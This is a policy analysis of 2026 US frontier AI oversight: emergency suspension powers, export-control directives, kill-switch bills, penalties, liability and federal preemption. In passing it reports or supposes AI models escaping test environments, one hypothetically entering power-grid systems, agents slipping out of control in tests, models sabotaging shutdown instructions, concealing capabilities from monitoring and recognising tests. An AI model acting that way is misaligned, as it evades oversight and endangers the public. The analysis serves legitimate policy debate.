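The two sides disagree about whether the danger was real. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the threat. The company later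 reported that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code, but its tests covered only the technique it knew about. The government didn't publish its own analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. It reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments.

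The directive's legal basis was thin. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't have it now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

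### What is documented and what is only reported

OpenAI has publicly confirmed the GPT-5.6 episode. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The article called this the first such request before a release. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that OpenAI then gave the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. The company described the step as voluntary and short-term but, according to Cybersecurity Dive, objected that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer networks.

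The evidence for a wider practice is weaker. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't give approval for private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

The White House finished the framework for voluntary reviews around its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from leaks. Three unnamed people said it would exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). By September, a coalition of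 groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the big companies had read the rules while developers of open models had largely been left out.

In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, and called the arrangement de facto licensing. The administration had made a deal in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the records. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

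ARI claimed in its August blueprint that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." It is fair to call the criteria unspecified, since nobody outside the process can read them. But the claim that releases are regularly prevented goes beyond the public record, which contains one withdrawal and one delayed launch. ARI lists no other cases, although there could easily be some, since the process is secret.

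Companies have good reason to treat the voluntary path as compulsory. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow that path (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that letters like the one to Anthropic don't need sign-off from other departments.

### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

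The July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace improvised letters with a procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model, but only if the model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk.

Suppose the July text is law, and Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, has a new model that only its own engineers use.

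- March 1: Cedar reports that the model escaped from a test and got into a power company's control systems. (An IVO's referral could also start the process.)
- March 2: The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent and gives Cedar, say, two days to fix the problem. If the model were already cutting off power, the Secretary could skip the notice and the chance to fix it.
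- March 4: Cedar's repair fails, and the Secretary issues a provisional order suspending the model. The order must state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, such as a test environment that outside experts can't break out of.
- April 18: The provisional order expires after 45 days. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order.
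- July 17: A final order issued on April 18 expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.

Cedar could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and appeal if it lost. The Secretary would have to lift the order early if Cedar met the conditions or the danger passed. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

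These are real protections, and Anthropic had none of them in June. But the two orders together could last 135 days, and a company that won its case in June could already have lost its lead over its rivals.

ARI's plan would involve a judge much sooner. Its emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The government would have to start the court case, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves that to the company. ARI's arrangement is better, because officials can disconnect a model in an afternoon and three days should be enough to write down why they did it. The judge would have to learn a lot in a short time, but the model would remain off in the meantime.

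### Would the bill end the informal practice?

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, this procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would take away some power as well as grant it, because a Secretary who feared a catastrophe could no longer send a private letter and skip the finding, hearing and deadline.

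The Fable directive shows how an official might get around that limit. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence use, and a future Secretary could argue that this ground is separate from catastrophic risk. Congress could prevent this by barring officials from using export controls to shut down a model inside the United States. The bill also would not clearly stop the White House from *asking* a company to delay, as it did with GPT-5.6. But such a request would put less pressure on the company if it knew that officials had to prove an imminent catastrophe before they could order a delay.

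On the public evidence, Fable would not have met the bill's test, because a few minor software flaws fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the bill's emergency authority applies only at that threshold. For smaller dangers, the government would have to sue or, under Trahan's November revision, issue a corrective order. That limit is sensible, because a product with hundreds of millions of users shouldn't disappear overnight over a flaw that its developer can fix in two weeks.

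### The other proposals

| Proposal | Status | Power | Trigger | Check on officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July version | Suspend or restrict a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Time limits, hearing, federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Order a developer to slow or shut down a model | Possible catastrophic harm | Consultation with two other officials |
| Senate draft | Press reports | Block a model's release | Model judged unsafe | Challenge in federal court |
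| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Stop a dangerous model | "Serious and immediate danger" | Due process, with details to come |
| California recommendations | Report | Order a shutdown; cap recursive self-improvement | An emergency, for shutdowns | For the legislature to decide |

The Senate draft comes closest to an approval power. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Reuters learned its terms from two Senate aides and two other people. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have. The bill would create a licensing system if every advanced model had to pass a government test before release, but most releases would go ahead without officials' involvement if they could only object to particular models.

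A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the emergency power to the Homeland Security Department, which would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill would also require developers to keep a working way to slow, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to train (Tom's Hardware, *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*).

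California's November report also pairs the two ideas. Companies would develop shutdown procedures and have someone verify them, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 would similarly have required a shutdown mechanism. The procedures matter because an order achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* advises companies to run live drills and find out what else stops working when they turn a model off. Legislators should want to know that too, because a badly planned shutdown could itself hurt people if hospitals come to depend on the model.

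### Harm that nobody can undo

The best argument for these powers is that a company can release a delayed model later, whereas nobody can reverse a pandemic. By the logic of Judge Hand's negligence test, officials should suspend a model if the burden of suspending it is less than the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose that suspending a popular model for 45 days would cost its developer and customers $5 billion. If the feared catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the suspension is worthwhile as long as it lowers the probability by more than 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. Officials could justify that on modest evidence. But if the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the smallest amount of property damage that the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic, the suspension would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent it. The case for an emergency power is therefore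 very strong for mass deaths, but much weaker for the smallest losses the bill covers.

How much a suspension lowers the probability also depends on what else an attacker could use. Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit as Fable. If that finding is right, withdrawing Fable hardly reduced this particular danger, and defenders lost a good tool for more than two weeks.

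A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In the Fable episode, Anthropic announced the shutdown the day it received the letter. With such models, officials can often wait to act until something goes wrong after release, although they can't undo an attack that has already happened.

Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, an order to the developer can't delete their copies or restore safeguards they have removed. Government's only real chance to stop such a model is before publication, so requiring approval is easiest to justify for open-weight models. Yet the White House framework reportedly exempts open models and concentrates on the products that are easiest to recall.

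The administration has a reason for this. Open models don't yet match the best American ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted, and many come from Chinese developers whom an American approval rule wouldn't reach. A strict rule might push American users toward Chinese models. That is a good argument against reviewing every open model, but it would not justify exempting an American open model as capable as Mythos, because nobody could undo a mistaken release.

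### Danger before release

The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's own tests, so neither the June order's 30-day preview nor the Senate draft's blocking power, at least as Reuters described it, would have prevented the breach.

The FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan both cover development and internal use. For such a power to work, officials would have to learn about the danger while they could still stop it. In the Cedar example, they acted because Cedar reported the escape within hours. The bill would allow Cedar 72 hours to report, and by then a model that was copying itself to other computers could be impossible to contain. Emergency powers over internal use therefore need fast incident reports and, ideally, a government tester who already knows the model.

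### Vague triggers

Bureau of AI objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment, and that the summaries of the proposals don't specify what evidence would meet either standard. The FRONTIER Act's trigger puts numbers on the size of the harm, which makes it look more precise, but the Secretary would still have to estimate how likely the harm was. "Impending" is also imprecise, since it could mean tomorrow or next month.

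If the trigger is vague, an overcautious Secretary could suspend a harmless model, and one reluctant to upset a large company could decline to act by saying the danger wasn't imminent yet.

Tying decisions about stopping a model to observable events would help. The Kill Switch Act's list of incidents that developers must report includes a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or concealing a capability from monitoring. Congress could require the Secretary to decide within a day of such an event whether to issue an order, and to explain any decision not to. A fixed list shouldn't be the only trigger, since the first real emergency may well involve something that nobody thought to include. For events not on the list, the law could require stronger evidence.

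### Orders for political reasons

Officials with the power to stop a model could also use it against companies they dislike. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the directive's breadth unprecedented and reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

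No public evidence proves a political motive. Amazon's researchers had found a real flaw, and OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the government, also had to limit a model two weeks later. But the official who spoke to FOX Business also complained that dealing with Anthropic had created a lack of trust. An official may reasonably care whether a company will fix a problem. But a court can check whether a model was dangerous much more easily than whether a company was trustworthy, so a statute should make the order depend on the model's danger.

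The companies don't want to return to having no review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both pressing the administration to codify a process instead of deciding case by case. While complying with the June directive, Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

A statute with public criteria and court review would make political misuse harder but not impossible. Under the FRONTIER Act, the power would still belong to a Commerce Secretary whom the president can fire, and judges tend to defer to the executive branch on national security. Courts are also much better at overturning a bad order than at forcing an official to issue a necessary one. The reports to Congress would show how the Secretary had used the power, but they would be more useful if they also listed warnings the Secretary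 had received and decided not to act on.

### A cap on recursive self-improvement

The third power, to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, is the newest and the hardest to write into law. The Governor of California announced in November that the state's experts had recommended it. The announcement cited dozens of recent escapes from test environments and warned that people could lose the ability to see and control how AI develops.

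An emergency order doesn't suit this danger. Suppose each of a company's models designs the next one, each is slightly harder to understand than the last, and none of them does anything alarming. Early on, officials couldn't show that any particular model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By the time they could, the company might no longer understand its systems well enough to fix them.

A cap would have to specify what it limits. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input." Under a literal reading, a company could avoid that definition by having one engineer approve each step without understanding it. A legislature could instead limit how much computing power a company gives to research that AI runs by itself, or require a pause for outside testing after a set gain in capability. Either rule would be easier to check,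 but the computing limit would also restrict harmless research, and the pause would depend on tests that models may recognize as tests.

A developer might also avoid a state cap by moving its automated research to a data center in Texas. A federal cap would be harder to avoid within the United States, but none of the federal proposals in the table clearly includes one.

Legislators also don't yet have the information they need to choose a number. ARI's confidential quarterly reports on automated research would supply it, and they would burden developers much less than a cap set too low. The best course for 2027 would be a law that requires those reports immediately and also gives officials the power to impose a cap, so that they don't have to ask the legislature for that power after the reports become alarming.

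## What happens to a developer that breaks the rules?

Officials would rarely need to suspend a model, because most violations would be routine, such as a late incident report, a skipped test or a misleading sentence in a safety framework. The usual sanction for these is a fine, which on its own deters a company only if breaking the rule costs more than it brings in.

| Law or bill | Who can sue | Maximum fine per violation | Does each day count separately? | Criminal liability |
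|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million | No such rule | None |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $3 million for later violations, less for a first | No clear rule | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | $3 million for later violations, less for a first | No clear rule | None |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | US attorney general, or state ones who opt in | $1 million | Yes | None |
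| FRONTIER Act, registration | Same | $10,000 | Yes | None |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | US attorney general | $10 million | Yes | Up to 10 years in prison if willful |

The federal figures come from the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives, and Trahan's November revision may change them.

New York and California both initially proposed higher fines. According to Brookings, New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before the governor's amendments reduced them. The California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in fines from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to SB 53.

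California's fines apply only to large frontier developers, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A smaller developer that never publishes a transparency report breaks the act but faces no fine under it.

The federal bill has a different weakness. If the US attorney general sues over a violation, any state lawsuit over the same violation must wait. The state can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore file its own case, settle it cheaply and probably block the state lawsuits.

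### What a million dollars means to a frontier developer

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Over 92 days, that is about $185 million a day. For a company of that size:

- a $1 million fine under SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue;
- a $3 million fine in New York or Illinois equals about 23 minutes;
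- the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day is about 0.5 percent of daily revenue;
- its $10 million a day for defying an emergency order is about 5 percent;
- its $10,000 a day for operating without registration equals about five seconds of revenue.

Despite that revenue, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. A million dollars is small next to that figure too.

It is more useful to compare the fine with what a company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, skips a six-week biology trial that its framework promises, and the new model brings in an extra $20 million a day. Launching six weeks early would bring in $840 million, and the first 72 minutes would cover California's maximum fine of $1 million.

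Even the fine for defying an emergency order may be too low on its own. If a suspended model earned half of Anthropic's daily revenue, a company that kept it running would take in about $92 million a day and pay $10 million. The bill therefore backs the fine with court enforcement. Once the attorney general shows that a developer has violated an order or is about to, the court must order it to comply and can hold it in contempt if it still refuses.

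The bill also sets criminal penalties, including prison, for violating emergency orders. These apply to the company and to anyone who willfully directs a violation. Executives can pass a fine on to shareholders, but not a prison sentence. The bill creates no other crimes, although general federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency.

### Counting violations

The size of a fine often depends less on the maximum than on how a court counts violations. Suppose Cedar skips the promised trial for three models, and each is on sale for 100 days before anyone finds out.

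In California, three broken promises could cost a developer up to $3 million. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the total there could reach $7 million, but only if the second and third releases count as later violations. If the state must win a first case before the higher limit applies, the maximum is $3 million, the same as in California.

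Under the FRONTIER Act, Cedar's penalty could be $3 million or $300 million, depending on how many days its violation lasted. Each day on which a violation "continues" counts separately, but the bill doesn't define when a violation continues. A failure to publish a framework clearly continues until the company publishes it, but it is less clear whether a failure to run a promised trial does too. Cedar would argue that it broke its promise once per model, on the day of release. The government would reply that the violation lasted until Cedar ran the trial. Congress should define the term in the bill, because a hundredfold difference in penalties is too much to leave to a judge.

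State prosecutors also have some room in how they count violations. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the state laws, unlike the June federal draft, don't clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, so a state might penalize several violations on the same day. It suggested that the federal structure could therefore be less strict. For a violation that lasts months, however, a daily fine is likely to be much tougher than a single one.

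### The chance of getting caught

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that what deters an offender is the expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of detection × size of the penalty

Suppose skipping a trial saves a company $50 million, and the fine for skipping it is $300 million. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $30 million, and a company that cared only about money would skip the trial. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected penalty is $60 million, and the company would run the trial. Doubling the fine instead would raise the expected penalty by the same amount.

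But if the fine is $1 million, a company certain to be caught would still pay less than the trial costs. Better detection therefore can't make SB 53's fines a sufficient financial deterrent. It can still change behavior, because a company that is exposed may lose customers, staff and political goodwill, and most companies don't decide whether to obey the law purely by the size of the fine.

The summer's incidents suggest that outside officials had a poor chance of detecting problems. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Until then, an official who read only what OpenAI knew would not have learned that the tests were involved.

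Reporting duties help enforcement by giving officials information they would otherwise have to discover and by creating a violation that is easy to prove. A prosecutor needs experts to show that a safety test was inadequate, but can show that a report was late mostly from the dates on which the company learned of the incident and filed the report. However, a company will stay silent if reporting is likely to hurt it more than silence would, so the penalty for concealing an incident should be well above the penalty for the lapse that caused it.

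Employees are the other main source of information, but the laws protect them unevenly. California's whistleblowers can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they can win only court orders and attorneys' fees under SB 53. A researcher who loses her job and millions of dollars in unvested stock would have to seek damages under other laws. The legislature also removed contractors from the act's protection, though they may do some of the testing. New York's act and the July federal bill don't protect whistleblowers.

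Congress could pay people who report violations as well as protect them. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. SB 53's fines are too small for that model, since even 30 percent of $1 million is little compensation for ending a career at a frontier laboratory. If daily fines added up to $300 million, the reward could be $30 million or more.

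### SB 53's first year

By early December 2026, California had not announced a fine under SB 53. The first public allegation of a violation came in February, when the Midas Project filed a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action has followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little of developers.

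The reporting rules proved inadequate in a harder case, the Hugging Face breach. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta formally investigated the breach anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, fifteen states, including Texas and Florida, also told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show they were safe.

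On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both are older and broader than SB 53, under which the article mentions no claim. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators under subpoena about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 after a year of mandatory transparency.

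In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the breach. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The older law offers Bonta remedies that SB 53's penalty section doesn't. He is asking for orders that would change how OpenAI works, and for any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. Eighty incidents and two defendants would come to $400,000. If the judge counted each of a million Californians who read a misleading safety promise, the maximum would be $5 billion.

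The larger method has some precedent. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, and roughly 240,000 violations survived the appeal.

Bonta needs technical staff to win a case like this. Hirst and Hossain reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists." Hiring them would also raise the expected penalty for other developers, since detecting a violation achieves little if the state can't prove it.

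### Suing over harm

People who suffer harm can sue without waiting for an official to act. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonable developer would have done, that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm was real and measurable. Under strict liability for defective products, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product.

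States are already testing these theories in lawsuits over chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation under the state's consumer law. Boone reported that by mid-November at least eight states were suing the company over harm from ChatGPT.

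Causation is easier to prove in such cases than after a biological attack, because a chatbot's conversations with a victim may be on record. Published frameworks could also help victims. If a developer promised to block certain requests and didn't, its framework is good evidence of what it thought a careful company should do.

Lawsuits have an advantage over fines because damages grow with the harm. A developer that expects to pay for any harm it causes therefore has a reason to look for dangers that regulators haven't thought of.

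### When the harm is larger than the company

That incentive weakens once the harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and a $2 billion safeguard would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The safeguard prevents $10 billion in expected losses, so society should want it. But the owners can't lose more than the $500 billion their company is worth, so the safeguard prevents only $500 million of their own expected losses. They would do better financially to leave it out.

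The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. If the accident caused $10 million in damage, a jury would add punitive damages for the risk to everyone. The idea is attractive because it would punish near misses while the company can still pay. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm, which would usually keep them below $100 million in this example. A legislature would probably have to create a separate penalty to exceed that limit.

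Compulsory insurance could also help. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer first, charge more for weak security and refuse to cover reckless tests. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring boilers in 1866, when explosions were common, and sent engineers to inspect them. It could learn from many explosions what made a boiler dangerous. Insurers have no comparable record for frontier models, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Some insurers are already limiting their coverage of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

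The insurance system for nuclear power offers a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant's operator must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. With only a handful of developers, though, it might cover a $10 billion cyberattack but not a pandemic.

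Neither SB 53 nor the July FRONTIER Act requires developers to carry insurance. Requiring insurance for losses of up to several billion dollars would be worthwhile, but for the worst cases, the prospect of paying damages can't replace safety rules.

### The suit to stop frontier development

Some plaintiffs are suing to prevent harm before it happens. On November 12, four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

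Those warnings help show that the danger was foreseeable, which is often hard to prove. The plaintiffs also do not have to trace a catastrophe to one model, because they are seeking a court order rather than damages.

Private plaintiffs face a different obstacle. Since 2004, they have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the unfair practice cost them money or property. In 2023, the California Supreme Court ruled that an organization can meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to counter the practice, as long as it didn't do so merely to bring the lawsuit. Public Citizen may be able to show something similar. The requirement doesn't apply to Bonta, the attorney general.

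The remedy sought, a halt to frontier AI at five companies, is the weakest part of the case. California judges can decline to decide unfair competition claims that would require them to set complex economic policy, and ordering this halt clearly would. No U.S. legislature has ordered one. A narrower order is more plausible. A judge who found it unfair to test hacking agents without working monitors could forbid only that practice.

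## Should federal law override state law?

States have done most of the enforcement so far, but Congress could take away much of that power. Every version of Obernolte and Trahan's bill contains a clause on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Many groups that support the bill's safety duties have objected to that clause.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In *express preemption*, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. In *implied preemption*, a court decides that federal law overrides a state law even though no statute expressly says so. That can happen if a company can't obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave no room for state rules.

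Congress can set a floor or a ceiling for state law. The federal minimum wage is a floor of $7.25 an hour, and states may require more. Federal meat inspection law also sets a ceiling, because states can't add to its rules for slaughterhouses. In 2012, the Supreme Court therefore rejected a California law that banned slaughtering pigs too sick or weak to walk and selling their meat. The Court held that the sales ban was in effect a rule for slaughterhouses.

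Even a federal floor doesn't protect every stricter state rule. In 2000, the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit against Honda for not putting an airbag in a 1987 car. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and a successful suit would have taken away that choice. The Court did so even though the federal statute expressly preserved such lawsuits. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a state that banned a model that had passed a federal assessment.

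### From a moratorium to a proposed floor

In 2025, the House's tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with little federal regulation to replace them. Technology companies were asking for a federal law that would override state laws and regulate AI lightly, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

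By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That month, President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't override state laws by executive order alone, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9 and made such challenges its "sole responsibility."

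The order also gave the Commerce Department until March 11 to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. States that kept those laws would lose access to federal broadband program money for purposes other than building networks. The threat is legally weak because Congress created the program in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, and a state could argue that the president can't add that condition alone.

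Trump's administration also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). New York still enacted the RAISE Act, and Illinois still passed SB 315.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The June draft required considerably more of developers than that phrase suggests. IAPP's *A View from DC* observed that the draft's focus on frontier models would have seemed out of place before the administration changed its position on overseeing them.

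The House sponsors have since made concessions to the states, though not steadily. Their June draft would have barred a broad class of state laws for three years. The July bill covers a narrower class but has no expiry date. On November 19, Trahan's summary changed the clause to "floor preemption," which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law.

### The task force in court

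The Justice Department has entered at least two lawsuits over state AI laws, both brought by xAI. Neither involves a frontier safety law.

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department objected in particular to an exemption for AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It argued that the exemption let companies treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires. In Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), a senior department official accused Colorado of forcing a "woke DEI ideology" on AI companies.

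Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By July, the state had replaced the law with a milder one. xAI got the relief it needed, at least for a while, but the court did not decide whether the original law was constitutional. The department's argument about diversity would also be little use against SB 53, which doesn't sort people into groups.

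In August, the Justice Department backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on technology that generates realistic nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party to the case (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*).

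On September 4, the judge refused to block the Minnesota law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the ruling mainly to xAI's delay of almost three months in suing after the law passed and to the lack of irreparable harm. The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed.

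The two cases are a poor substitute for an act of Congress. A lawsuit can overturn one state law at a time, and only if that law is unconstitutional or conflicts with a federal statute. Since Congress has passed no frontier safety statute, the task force has little basis for arguing that SB 53 conflicts with one.

### One state rule under three versions of the bill

Suppose a state requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours and to have their safety practices audited every year by an auditor the state picks.

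| Version | 24-hour reports | Audit by a state-picked auditor | Duration of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Barred for incidents before release, probably allowed after it | Barred, at least for testing and other work before release | Three years |
| July bill | Barred | Barred | No expiry |
| November summary | Allowed | Probably allowed | No bar on more protective laws |

The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) targeted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. States could still regulate what happens after a model becomes available to others, so a state could probably demand a quick report if criminals misused a product already on sale. If the model broke out of a test before release, as in the Hugging Face breach, the federal deadline of 15 days would apply instead. An audit of how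 a company tests models and decides whether to release them would clearly count as regulating "development."

The July clause, in *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is easier to apply to this example. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Both parts of the state's rule fall in those areas and go beyond the federal bill, which allows 72 hours in most cases and lets developers choose their auditors.

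The state would still have two partial ways around the July clause. It could impose the same conditions on developers that sell AI to the state government, because the bill preserves state purchasing rules. It could also require every company to report a data breach within 24 hours, because the bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers.

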